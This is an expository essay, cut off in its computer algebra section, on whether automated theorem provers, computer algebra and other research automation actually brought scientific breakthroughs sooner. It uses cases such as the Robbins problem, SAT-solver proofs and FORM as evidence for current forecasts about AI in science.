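# Did automating research speed up discovery? Theorem provers, computer algebra, drug screening and genomics as evidence for AI forecasts

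## What would count as speeding up discovery?

Research automation means using machines to do parts of scientific work. It began in the 1950s, when computer programs first proved theorems in logic, and four branches of it are now old enough to have a track record. Automated theorem provers search for a proof of a stated claim without step-by-step human guidance. Computer algebra systems manipulate formulas exactly, so a physicist can integrate or factor an expression that would fill a notebook. In high-throughput screening, robots run laboratory tests, called assays, on very many compounds to find those with a wanted biological effect. Drug companies in the 1990s paired it with combinatorial chemistry, which produces large numbers of compounds to test. Genome-wide association studies, common since the late 2000s, test genetic variants across the whole genome for statistical links to a disease.

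All four technologies made slow work far faster. Whether they also brought major discoveries sooner is a separate question, and it matters to a current dispute about AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, predicted in 2024 that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The same year, the economist Daron Acemoglu thought advances that large were unlikely within a decade. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) compare such views in *AI in Science* and judge it too early to say who is right. The older technologies can be judged now, because some have been in use for sixty years.

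### Trying combinations

All four technologies support recombinative research, which combines known elements to find new results. Teng, an economist at Yale, traces the idea to Joseph Schumpeter, who held that new combinations of existing things drive development.

In logic, the elements are statements and rules of inference. A prover that has the statements "every prime above 2 is odd" and "p is a prime above 2" can apply a rule to derive "p is odd", then try combining that with every other statement it has. A chemist combines building blocks into molecules. If a compound has three positions and there are 100 building blocks for each, a million compounds are possible. A geneticist pairs genes with diseases. Roughly 20,000 human genes and, say, 1,000 diseases give 20 million pairs, any of which might be a causal link worth knowing.

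In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) start from the fact that someone with access to n pieces of knowledge can form 2ⁿ combinations, since each piece is either in or out. Ten pieces give 1,024 combinations, twenty give about a million and forty about a trillion. They assume that most are worthless. Speed alone adds little, because a machine that works a thousand times faster can exhaust the combinations of only about ten more pieces.

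Before computers existed, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in an essay on mathematical creation that anybody can make new combinations and that nearly all of them are without interest. "Invention is discernment, choice," he wrote, and he thought the rules for choosing were too delicate for any machine to apply. Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* reproduces the essay at length. Language models have since proved him too pessimistic about machines, but his distinction between making combinations and choosing among them is still useful. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) bases a model of economic growth on a similar distinction.

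### Five steps, and the ones machines took over

Research can be divided into five steps. Researchers propose candidates, test them in a way that takes little time or money, select the ones that deserve more of both, confirm those by the standard their field trusts, and put the results to use. For a drug, the early test might be an assay in a plastic dish, and confirmation means trials in patients. For a theorem, the early test might be a check of small cases, and confirmation means a complete proof.

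In their 2026 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues divide the process differently, into generating questions, ideas and designs and then testing them. For the older technologies, the more important distinction is between cheap tests and expensive confirmation, because machines mostly sped up the cheap tests.

| Technology | What the machine took over | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Automated theorem provers | Proposing inference steps, testing whether they reach the goal, and confirming the proof | Selecting which theorems are worth proving; using them |
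| Computer algebra | Testing: the calculation that a proposed formula or method calls for | Proposing, selecting, most of confirming, using |
| Screening with combinatorial chemistry | Proposing compounds in bulk and testing them | Selecting leads; confirming them in animals and patients; treating people |
| Genome-wide association | Proposing and testing, since every measured variant is a candidate | Selecting the gene behind a signal; confirming that acting on it helps; making a drug |

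Theorem provers are unusual in that they also handle confirmation, because a proof whose every step follows from the rules needs little further checking. The remaining problem is knowing which theorems people would want. In medicine, nearly all the expensive work comes after the machine has done its part.

An automated step can still take up scientists' time. In an essay for the OECD, Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri describe synthetic biology laboratories where robots took over repetitive jobs such as pipetting, but scientists then had to prepare and supervise the robots and to check and standardise much larger volumes of data.

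### Three quantities that people confuse

Flanagan and colleagues also complain that debates about scientific productivity shift between several meanings of "productivity". Three quantities need separate names. Output volume is the number of things a research process produces, such as theorems, compounds, associations or papers. The rate of frontier breakthroughs is the number of results per year that the field itself ranks as major, such as a solution to a long-open named problem or the approval of a first-in-class drug (one that works by a mechanism no earlier approved drug used). Breakthroughs per unit of effort is that rate divided by the researcher-years or inflation-adjusted money used.

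The number of papers, the number of breakthroughs and the number of breakthroughs per researcher-year can diverge widely, as a hypothetical institute illustrates. It employs 100 researchers, who test 1,000 candidates a year. Fifty give a positive result, and each becomes a paper. The institute can properly follow up only ten of the fifty, and one of those ten turns out to be major. It therefore produces 50 papers and one breakthrough a year, which is one breakthrough per 100 researcher-years.

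Now suppose the lab buys a robot. The same staff test 10,000 candidates, get 500 positives and publish 500 papers. The budget for proper follow-up is unchanged, so they still take ten candidates forward, and one in ten still proves major. Output volume has risen tenfold, while the other two quantities have stayed the same.

This result assumes that the ten candidates chosen from 500 are no better than the ten chosen from 50. If the cheap test ranks candidates well, the ten chosen from 500 should be better, and the institute might get two or three breakthroughs a year. If the ranking is mostly noise, the extra candidates add little or nothing. Breakthroughs per unit of effort also depend on staffing. If the robot needs fifty more staff to run it, they fall by a third even though the yearly rate stays the same. If the robot lets the institute manage with fifty researchers, the rate is again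 unchanged but each breakthrough takes half as much effort, a gain that a count of breakthroughs would miss.

A field's progress can stay steady while its research productivity falls. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as new ideas divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for half a century, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

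Many studies count scientific papers as the output of research. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues instead use the number of papers on a disease to measure research effort, and years of life saved to measure output. By this measure, a surge in publications with no change in mortality is a fall in productivity, whereas a count of papers would show a large increase in output.

Breakthroughs are much harder to count than papers. *Could AI slow science?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, finds flaws in most of the available measures. One measure treats a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing its predecessors. By that test AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, is not disruptive. Another measure is how recent the work behind each year's Nobel prizes is. The share published in the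 preceding 20 years fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015, which could mean fewer great discoveries or slower recognition of them. Solutions to named problems and first-in-class drug approvals are cruder measures, but a field can at least agree on when they happened.

### Why the question is hard to answer

To settle whether a machine sped up discovery, we would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if nobody had built it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so every study has to find a substitute for it. The most obvious substitute, the same field before the machine arrived, is a poor one.

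A simple chart of discoveries over time can make automation look useless, partly because fields often automate in response to slowing progress. Agrawal and colleagues argued for AI search tools in 2019 partly because US productivity growth had dropped from 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 to 0.40% between 2004 and 2014, and researchers were struggling to master a growing stock of knowledge. Suppose a field had ten breakthroughs in one decade and, with the easy problems solved, was heading for five in the next. It automates and gets seven. The chart shows a fall from ten to seven, even though automation added two breakthroughs.

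The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because well-funded and ambitious laboratories tend to get new equipment early and would have done better than other laboratories even without it.

The benefits of automation can also take years to appear. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says designing one drug takes ten years on average. A screening robot that started work in 1995 would affect drug approvals from about 2005, and by then regulators' demands and the diseases that companies pursued had also changed. Anyone judging too early would see the money spent but no benefits.

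Finally, breakthroughs are rare, so their number varies a lot by chance. If a field averages four a decade and they occur at random, it will have six or more in about one decade out of five. A rise from four to six after a new machine is introduced is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed, whereas a rise from 4,000 papers to 6,000 would be clear evidence. Partly for this reason, studies of automation tend to measure the volume of output.

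### What evidence there is

Before-and-after series are the most common kind of evidence. In the drug series in Bloom and colleagues, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year showed very little trend from 1970, while research effort rose ninefold by 2014. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007 but by only a factor of 5 by 2014, because approvals had increased in recent years. The size of the decline therefore depends heavily on where the series stops. Bloom and colleagues also warn that a count of drugs ignores how important each one is. And because such a series reflects everything that happened to the industry, it cannot by itself show whether any one machine sped up discovery.

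A second approach starts with successes, such as every first-in-class drug from some period or every famous conjecture that was settled, and traces each one to the method that produced it. Its great advantage is that it leaves out minor results. But each method's share of successes has to be compared with its share of spending. Supplying a third of the new drugs is impressive if screening received a tenth of the money, and dismal if it received two-thirds. This approach also cannot show whether another method would have reached the same drug a year later.

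Natural experiments, in which timing or circumstance gives a tool to some parts of a field and not to others, come closer to showing what would have happened without the tool. Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026) uses the release of AlphaFold's predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins in July 2021. Proteins whose structures scientists had already worked out by experiment gained little from the release, while the other 92% of the 570,000 proteins in the sample gained a usable structure. Basic research on this second group rose by 16 to 25% relative to the first, but early-stage drug testing did not detectably rise, in data Hill and Stein describe as noisy. The comparison accounts for trends that affect all proteins alike, but it cannot fully separate new research from research that moved from one group to the other. Hill and Stein also say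 it is too early to look for new drugs.

Laboratory experiments offer the cleanest comparison. An experimenter gives a tool to a random half of a group of scientists, sets everyone the same task and compares the results. But such a trial can time only one step over days or weeks, which is a long way from an approved drug. There is also little evidence of this kind for the older machines. Flanagan and colleagues note that few scholars have studied how automation affects the content of scientific work.

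### Two hypotheses

Optimists hold that automation brings breakthroughs sooner. The economist Paul Romer argued in 1993 that there are so many possible combinations that even if only a tiny fraction are valuable, a great deal remains to be found. Whoever searches faster should reach the valuable ones earlier, and people freed from routine work can spend their time on judgement. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) offers some support, reporting that in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, 5% of papers using both AI and supercomputers reach the top 1% by citations. Teams with supercomputers are probably stronger than average, though, so part of that fivefold advantage may come from the people.

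The rival hypothesis is that automation mainly multiplies minor results. On this view, discovery was limited by the ability to tell good candidates from bad, the money to confirm them, or the number of readers, rather than by the supply of candidates. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the number of scientific papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when the hold-up is a toll booth. They also suggest that more output can do harm, because scientists can read only so much and a flood of papers pushes them back towards work that is already famous. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds that earlier technologies did not deliver what their champions predicted.

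Some findings can support either an optimistic or a sceptical view of AI's effect on discovery. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI are 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for novel recombination, but only 5 points more likely to introduce a new term. Optimists can cite the unusual combinations, and sceptics the shortage of new concepts.

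The two hypotheses make different predictions about the older machines. If automation brings breakthroughs sooner, major results should trace back to the automated step at least in proportion to the effort spent on it, and fields that automated should advance faster than similar fields that did not. If it mainly multiplies minor results, output should rise sharply while major results keep arriving at the old rate, often without the automated step. The answer may differ between machines. In models by the economist Joshua Gans, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises, AI of limited or moderate power makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists favour incremental research there, and only sufficiently capable AI leads them to pursue more novel work.

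## What did automated theorem provers add to mathematics?

Of the four technologies, theorem provers should have had the best chance of speeding up breakthroughs, because they both find and confirm results. If trying combinations quickly is enough to make major discoveries, it should show in mathematics. Over seventy years, provers settled a few open problems, one of which had been open for sixty years, and derived millions of minor results, but most mathematicians took little notice.

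### From the Logic Theorist to resolution

Programs began proving theorems within a decade or so of the first electronic computers. Avigad recounts in *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics* that in 1954 the logician Martin Davis programmed a machine in Princeton to decide whether statements about the addition of whole numbers were true. The program ran badly, but it proved that the sum of two even numbers is even. In 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw followed with the Logic Theorist, which used rules of thumb to find proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". By 1960 a program called the Geometry Machine could prove nontrivial theorems of elementary geometry.

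Each of these programs worked in one small area. In 1965 John Alan Robinson made a single rule, resolution, practical for first-order logic, which can also express "for every x" and "there is an x". The rule takes "p or q" and "not q, or r" and concludes "p or r". This is valid because if q is false, p must hold, and if q is true, r must hold. To prove a theorem, a program adds the theorem's negation to the assumptions and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. Vampire, a leading modern prover, still proves theorems by refuting their negations, as *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) explains.

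Suppose the goal is to show that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n. There are three assumptions and the negated goal:

1. n is even, or n is odd.
2. n is not even, or n(n + 1) is even.
3. n is not odd, or n(n + 1) is even.
4. For some number, call it a, a(a + 1) is not even.

Resolving 2 with 4 gives "a is not even". Resolving that with 1 gives "a is odd". Resolving that with 3 gives "a(a + 1) is even", which contradicts 4 and completes the proof.

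The example omits the step in which the program matches statement 2, which is about any n, with statement 4, which is about a, by replacing n with a. Finding the substitution that makes two expressions equal is called unification. The substitution should be no more specific than necessary. To match R(x, f(a, y)) with R(b, z), a program replaces x with b and z with f(a, y), and leaves y open because nothing yet depends on it. Without unification, a program would have to write out statement 2 for 0, 1, 2 and so on before it could combine anything.

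The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) derives a contradiction from four statements of this form in two ways. Combining every statement with every other reaches the contradiction at line 21, after deriving one fact six times. Always using the most recent result reaches it at line 8.

### How fast the search grows

The waste is harmless in such a small example, but it grows quickly with the length of the proof. If a program can draw ten inferences at every step, there are 100 million possible sequences of eight steps and 10²⁰ of twenty. A computer checking a billion sequences a second would need about 3,000 years to check all the twenty-step ones.

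Real provers do better than this because they store each statement they derive and never derive it again from the same pair. But the number of stored statements still grows very quickly. Suppose a prover starts with 100 statements and one pair in ten yields something new. The 4,950 pairs give about 500 new statements in the first round. The second round gives about 17,000, the third about 16 million and the fourth about 12 trillion. A machine that can just manage the third round would still fail at the fourth even if it ran a thousand times faster. Research problems can call for derivations of thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

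Most of the progress in theorem provers came from finding steps they could skip. Provers discard a statement if they already have a more general one. Another strategy is never to combine two of the original assumptions, because the assumptions are normally consistent and any contradiction has to involve the negated goal. Such rules are a crude version of the discernment that Poincaré thought no machine could have. They filter statements by form, such as length or generality, and cannot take into account whether a mathematician would care about them.

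### The Robbins problem

The best-known success of these methods concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" (written +) and "not" (written n). In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to generate all its laws. The first two also hold for ordinary addition, where neither the order of the terms nor the placing of the brackets changes a sum. The third is known as Huntington's equation:

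- n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Soon afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace the third:

- n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Boolean algebra clearly obeys Robbins's equation. The term n(x + y) means "neither x nor y", and n(x + n(y)) means "y but not x". Together they cover every case in which x is false, so the outer "not" gives back x. Robbins and Huntington could not prove the converse, that anything obeying Robbins's equation and the first two laws must be a Boolean algebra. Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians, worked on it and gave it to students and visitors, but they could not prove it either.

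McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, describes how the Robbins problem was solved. In 1979 Steve Winker, then a student, heard of the problem, and Larry Wos of Argonne National Laboratory suggested that he look for extra conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. Argonne's provers easily confirmed some, such as n(n(x)) = x. Using ideas from the provers' searches, Winker then proved by hand that a much weaker condition is enough, namely that the algebra contains two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). For more than a decade, nobody made significant progress on the remaining step, which was to show that every Robbins algebra contains such a pair.

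William McCune, also at Argonne, wrote a new prover called EQP that handled only equations. It worked mainly by replacing part of an expression with something equal to it. It also treated a + b + c and c + a + b as the same expression, which avoided many pointless rearrangements but meant that two sums could match in an enormous number of ways. Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, gives the example of x + x + x and y + z + u + v, which match in 1,044,569 ways. A shortcut in EQP reduced these to 139, though in theory it could also have discarded matches needed for the proof.

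According to a *New York Times* account reproduced in a 1996 forum post, *breakthrough in AI*, McCune gave EQP the problem on 2 October and had a proof on 10 October. The successful search took about eight days on a single workstation processor and used about 30 megabytes of memory. The US Department of Energy reported that the proof had 15 steps. McCune then used the proof to guide an older prover, Otter, to a fully detailed version, which a very simple program checked.

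McCune guided EQP's search for the proof. Marciszewski's *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (1997) quotes him as saying that it was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He ran the program many times, looking at the output and changing the search settings between runs, including a limit on the length of the expressions that EQP would keep. Winker's condition also gave the search a closer target, although this help may not have been essential, because in McCune's *Solution of the Robbins Problem* the same search that proves another of Winker's conditions also yields Huntington's equation directly.

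The proof of the Robbins conjecture is one of the clearest cases of an automated prover producing a result sooner than mathematicians would have. Strong mathematicians had failed to prove it for sixty years, work had stalled, and no other proof was in sight. Hurd calls it the first time a computer found a checkable proof of something that had defeated mathematicians. Robbins, then 81, told the *Times* he was glad to have lived long enough to see it. McCune was less enthusiastic, and compared the computer to a colleague who is "sometimes helpful, but often not".

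People then spent years trying to understand the proof. Kauffman's *The Robbins problem* (2001) introduced a new notation for Boolean algebra to make the proof accessible to human readers. Grabowski's *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (2001) used a simplified version by Ingo Dahn to enter the proof in Mizar, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Veroff's *Robbins Algebra* (2002) replaced the chain of lemmas with a single derivation. Wampler-Doty's *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (2026) formalised a 2003 version by Allen Mann. Some machine proofs are still not understood. Wolfram's *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, written 25 years after he found a one-equation axiom for Boolean algebra, challenges readers to understand the computer's proof of it.

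### A small field that adopted provers

Mathematicians who study quasigroups and loops became regular users of theorem provers. A loop is like a group, the standard object for describing symmetry, except that (ab)c need not equal a(bc). A quasigroup also need not have an identity element. Because moving a bracket can change the value of a product, calculating by hand is slow and error-prone. But the axioms are few and mostly equations, which suits a prover well.

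*ATP in Loop Theory*, by Phillips and Stanovský, dates the first use of automated provers in loop theory to 1996, when Kenneth Kunen proved that quasigroups satisfying one of the Moufang laws are loops. Provers became a standard tool after a tutorial at a 2004 conference. The paper counts 21 papers that relied on them, including solutions to several long-standing open problems. In *Automated Theorem Proving in Algebra*, also by Phillips and Stanovský, five provers attempted 80 problems from the field, ranging from famous ones to small lemmas. Of these, 71 were solved by at least one prover and 38 by all five.

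Provers seem to have helped this field, though nobody can say by how much without a similar field that did not use them. In *ATP in algebra*, Stanovský calls provers "not so useful" for mathematics in general and says they very rarely prove an open problem directly. He recommends them for tedious technical steps in a conventional proof, for quick tests of conjectures that often turn out to be false, and for exhaustive searches.

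### Human plans and enormous case checks

Computers also helped prove better-known theorems, by checking long lists of cases after mathematicians had worked out how to reduce an infinite question to a finite one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Cook explains in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that they reduced the theorem to calculations on 1,834 configurations. A version in the proof assistant Coq followed in 2005, but there is still no proof that lets a reader see why four colours are enough. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson took a similar approach in 1998 to the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Referees could not check all the computer calculations, so Hales organised a project that had formally verified the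 whole proof by 2014.

SAT solvers made this kind of division of labour more common. A SAT solver takes a logical formula in yes/no variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. When its choices lead to a contradiction, it records the reason as a new condition, which can rule out a vast number of other combinations at once.

Schur numbers show how this works. The task is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to n so that no a + b = c has all three numbers in one colour. Two colours work up to n = 4. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. The number 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. Three colours work up to 13 and four up to 44, a value known since 1965. For five colours, mathematicians had a valid colouring up to 160 but did not know whether 161 was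 possible.

*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) proves that any colouring of the numbers 1 to 161 with five colours contains a solution to a + b = c in a single colour. There are about 10¹¹² such colourings. Heule turned the question into a formula with 805 variables, one for each pair of number and colour. Standard tools had no realistic chance of solving it, and even after he split the problem into millions of parts, his early estimates came to many decades of computing. A better rule for choosing where to split made the proof feasible.

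The empty hexagon problem needed still more human design. The problem is to find the smallest number of points in the plane, with no three in a line, that guarantees some six of them form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Mathematicians had shown by 2006 that some number suffices, and they had an example of 29 points with no such hexagon. Heule and Scheucher (2024), in *Happy Ending*, proved that the answer is 30. They described a set of points only by whether, for each three points taken from left to right, the third lies above or below the line through the other two. They estimated that the proof would take about 1,000 CPU years (one processor running for a year) with their initial formula and standard splitting. Better formulas and a hand-made split into 312,418 subproblems reduced that to about two. One of the main savings came after they noticed that the solver was discarding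 some of the conditions as redundant and worked out why.

| Result | Computing | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Robbins problem (1996) | About 8 days on one workstation processor | 15 steps |
| Pythagorean triples problem (2016) | About 4 CPU years to check | Over 200 terabytes |
| Schur number five = 160 (2017) | Over 14 CPU years to solve, about 36 to check | Over 2 petabytes |
| Empty hexagon number = 30 (2024) | Just under 2 CPU years, including checking | 180 terabytes |

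*SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) describes the Pythagorean result. The whole numbers up to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c², but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. The proof is too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians have to rely on programs to check it. These programs do not show that the formula given to the solver expresses the original question correctly. For the hexagon problem, Bernardo Subercaseaux and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to show this in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024). *Combinatorial Geometry of Erdős–Szekeres Type Problems* (2026) adds a second computer proof by another method.

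The SAT results also show that solvers can become much faster without settling many more problems. In 2006 it took 1,500 CPU hours to prove that 17 points always contain a convex hexagon, whether or not other points lie inside it. Heule and Scheucher's method does it in 8.5 seconds, more than 600,000 times faster. When Avigad wrote in 2024, the number of points needed to guarantee a convex seven-sided figure was still unknown, and so was the sixth Schur number.

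### Twenty-two million implications

The largest project by output was the Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024. It concerned the simplest kind of algebra, a set with one operation ∗ that combines any two elements into one. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as x ∗ y = y ∗ x. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, and the project aimed to determine, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether the first implies the second. Some cases are easy. For example, x ∗ y = y ∗ x does not imply (x ∗ y) ∗ z = x ∗ (y ∗ z), because taking the average of two numbers obeys the first law but breaks the second.

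Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that volunteers finished the project on 14 April 2025, with every answer formalised in Lean. About 37% of the implications are true. Only 10,657 of these needed direct proofs, because if A implies B and B implies C, nobody has to prove that A implies C. Automated provers supplied most of what was needed. The language models publicly available at the time helped to write code but contributed little to the hard cases.

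Disproving the false implications took far more ingenuity. Each refutation requires an algebra that satisfies the first law but not the second. Computer searches through small multiplication tables refuted the great majority. About two dozen cases needed their own delicate constructions, and the hardest took several months and over 4,000 lines of Lean.

In *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, Janota (2025) later measured how much one prover could have done unaided. He gave Vampire each of the 22 million questions separately, without chains. Two short passes settled 99.9% of them, and longer runs raised the total to 99.995%. Vampire proved all 8,173,585 true implications. The 1,062 questions it left open were all false implications, for which it had failed to find a counterexample. Of these, 310 require an infinite algebra, which a search through finite tables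 can never find.

This project produced far more results than any other in the history of theorem proving, but it would be hard to name a frontier breakthrough among its 22 million answers. It did find some curious new structures, including a family of algebras whose finite members always seem to have size n² or 2n², and it left one question about finite algebras open. Tao and his collaborators meant it as a pilot for a new way of working together, and chose a goal that suited machines. Bolan and colleagues wonder whether using provers so early made them miss more interesting human proofs. For one law, they had developed a theory before somebody found finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. They would never have found the theory if the counterexamples had come first.

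The provers still needed tuning, as in McCune's day. In a side project, Prover9, the successor to Otter, took several hours to find one proof, but only 0.2 seconds once somebody had found the right settings. People also still wanted to understand the results, and in a discussion archived by the Lean Community (2025), volunteers turned one of the project's machine proofs into something readable.

### Why most mathematicians took little notice

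In 2024, Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University who has used these tools for more than twenty years, concluded that automated reasoning had had "almost no impact at all on mathematics". He wrote that it had contributed to very few discoveries, even minor ones, and that few working mathematicians had ever used such a tool.

Avigad's main explanation is that mathematicians seldom ask the kind of question that provers answer. A prover that starts from the axioms for groups can derive equations that hold in every group. Algebraists want to classify all the groups of some kind, to understand complicated groups in terms of their parts, or to define new structures that make older results simpler. Such theorems are about whole collections of groups and the maps between them, and nobody reaches them by deriving one equation after another from the axioms. Avigad says few mathematicians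 have heard of the Robbins conjecture or have any interest in quasigroups, and that some are annoyed by the suggestion that such results have anything to do with real mathematics. He also blames unfamiliarity, since computer scientists and mathematicians publish differently and admire different things.

Avigad's verdict is about mathematics as a whole, so it is compatible with real gains in loop theory. He also acknowledges several successes. Mathematicians have received SAT results better than the algebraic ones, and Heule's Schur number result drew praise. But he thinks most mathematicians care about the value of a particular Schur number only because of its connection to Schur's theorem, which they consider important.

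Outside mathematics, automated reasoning has had a significant impact on hardware and software verification. The five steps of research help explain the difference. A chip designer already knows which statement needs proving, for instance that a circuit always multiplies correctly, so it doesn't matter that the prover can't choose worthwhile theorems. Such statements are also long and tedious, and their proofs don't need to be readable.

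The remaining success is inside proof assistants, where people write a proof and short automated procedures, called tactics, fill in routine steps. In 2004, Avigad's team finished a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out. The last file has 4,000 lines and calls the three main kinds of tactic more than 1,000 times. By 2024, Mathlib, the main mathematical library for the proof assistant Lean, contained more than 60,000 calls to the simplifier and more than 1,100 to a tactic for linear inequalities. A tool called Sledgehammer goes further by picking a couple of hundred possibly relevant theorems, sending them to outside provers such as Vampire, and rebuilding any proof they return.

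Tactics mostly save time in checking theorems that people have already proved, and not everyone relies on them. Georges Gonthier, who led the formal proofs of the four-colour theorem and of the Feit–Thompson theorem on finite groups, deliberately kept almost all automation out of the Feit–Thompson proof because he doubted that it would scale. When Avigad surveyed colleagues, most of those he considered best at formalisation used very little automation, probably because they knew the library well enough to write the steps themselves. He still expected more and more mathematicians to use the tools, and within two years language models were solving open problems that mathematicians cared about.

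## What did computer algebra change in mathematics and physics?

Many mathematicians use computer algebra, though few ever used a theorem prover. In *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, Colton calls systems such as Maple and Mathematica the most common programs in the field. Particle physicists wrote several of the early systems, and according to *Automatic Computation of Feynman Diagrams*, Mathematica grew out of a program that one of them, Stephen Wolfram, created in 1980.

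### Why algebra needs so little search

A theorem prover has to choose among many possible inferences at every step, whereas much of algebra involves no such choice. Colton gives the example of showing that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) is never a square when n is a positive whole number. He used Maple to calculate the first four values, 24, 120, 360 and 840, and noticed that each is one less than a square. He then guessed that the product equals the square of a quadratic, minus one, and tried quadratics until Maple confirmed (n² + 3n + 1)² − 1.

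Colton noticed the pattern, and confirming it is mechanical. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the powers of n gives n⁴ + 6n³ + 11n² + 6n on each side. Two polynomials are equal exactly when their coefficients match, so this procedure always determines whether they are equal. The theorem follows because no two positive squares differ by one.

Students learn integration as a collection of tricks, but around 1970 Robert Risch found a systematic procedure for functions built from powers, exponentials and logarithms. It either finds an integral of the same kind or proves that none exists. The procedure builds on a result from the 1830s, when Joseph Liouville showed that such an integral contains no new ingredients except logarithms.

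By Liouville's theorem, any elementary integral of x·e^(x²) must have the form p(x)·e^(x²), where p is a polynomial or a ratio of polynomials. Differentiating this gives (p′ + 2xp)·e^(x²), so p must satisfy p′ + 2xp = x, and p = ½ does. For e^(x²) on its own, the equation becomes p′ + 2xp = 1. No polynomial satisfies it, because 2xp contains a higher power of x than any term in p′. A short extra argument rules out ratios of polynomials, so e^(x²) has no elementary integral. The full procedure is long, and most systems include only parts of it.

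### From Schoonschip to FORM

Particle physicists needed computer algebra early. They predict how particles interact by adding up formulas, each represented by a Feynman diagram that shows one way the interaction can happen. Diagrams with more closed loops give finer corrections, but the algebra quickly becomes enormous.

Wolfram (2021), in *Tini Veltman (1931–2021)*, traces the idea of doing algebra by computer to a 1962 conversation among three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The conversation led to three early algebra systems, including Schoonschip, by the Dutch physicist Martinus Veltman. Veltman and Williams recall in *Schoonschip '91* that it first ran in December 1963. Its first job was to calculate a correction to the way photons interact with a charged particle of spin one. Ruijl (2023) notes in *Introduction to FORM* that the formula grew to about 50,000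 terms during the calculation, and that Veltman had to store it on tape.

Veltman wanted to know whether a family of theories, now the basis for describing the weak and strong forces, produced infinities that nobody could remove. His computer algebra program, Schoonschip, was working well by 1969, and Utrecht University's *Father of his own school of physics* reports that its results led him to conclude that his approach was not working as he had hoped. His student Gerard 't Hooft then found one that did, and the two shared the 1999 Nobel Prize in Physics. Computer algebra therefore contributed to a breakthrough at the frontier of physics, partly by showing Veltman that his approach was failing. 't Hooft supplied the decisive idea, and nobody can say how much later it would have come without the program.

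Schoonschip ran only on certain computers, so another Dutch physicist, Jos Vermaseren, started work on a successor, FORM, in 1984 and released it in 1989. Its main advantage is that it keeps the terms of a formula in order on disk, which lets it handle formulas far larger than the computer's memory. Quanta Magazine's *Crucial Computer Program for Particle Physics at Risk of Obsolescence* (2022) reports that over 200 institutions had downloaded FORM by the early 1990s, and that since 2000 a paper citing it has appeared every few days. *The FORM project* (2008) describes how physicists automated more of their work over time, first the algebra of vectors and matrices, then the manipulation of loop integrals, and then, between 1989 and 2000, the reduction of three-loop integrals to simpler ones.

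The reduction step relies on integration by parts, and a textbook integral shows the idea. Let I(n) be the integral of xⁿe⁻ˣ from zero to infinity. Integrating by parts gives I(n) = n·I(n − 1), so I(5) is 120 times I(0), and someone who needs fifty of these integrals has to work out only one. Feynman integrals obey similar relations, but with many exponents at once, and it is rarely obvious which relation to apply next. In 2000, the Italian physicist Stefano Laporta published an algorithm that gets around this problem. It writes out a very large number of relations with specific numbers for the exponents, ranks the integrals from simple to complicated, and solves the relations as one set of simultaneous equations, always eliminating the most complicated integral left. This leaves a short list of "master integrals". Ruijl gives the example of a single five-loop diagram whose 12,029,521 terms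 reduce to 23 master integrals.

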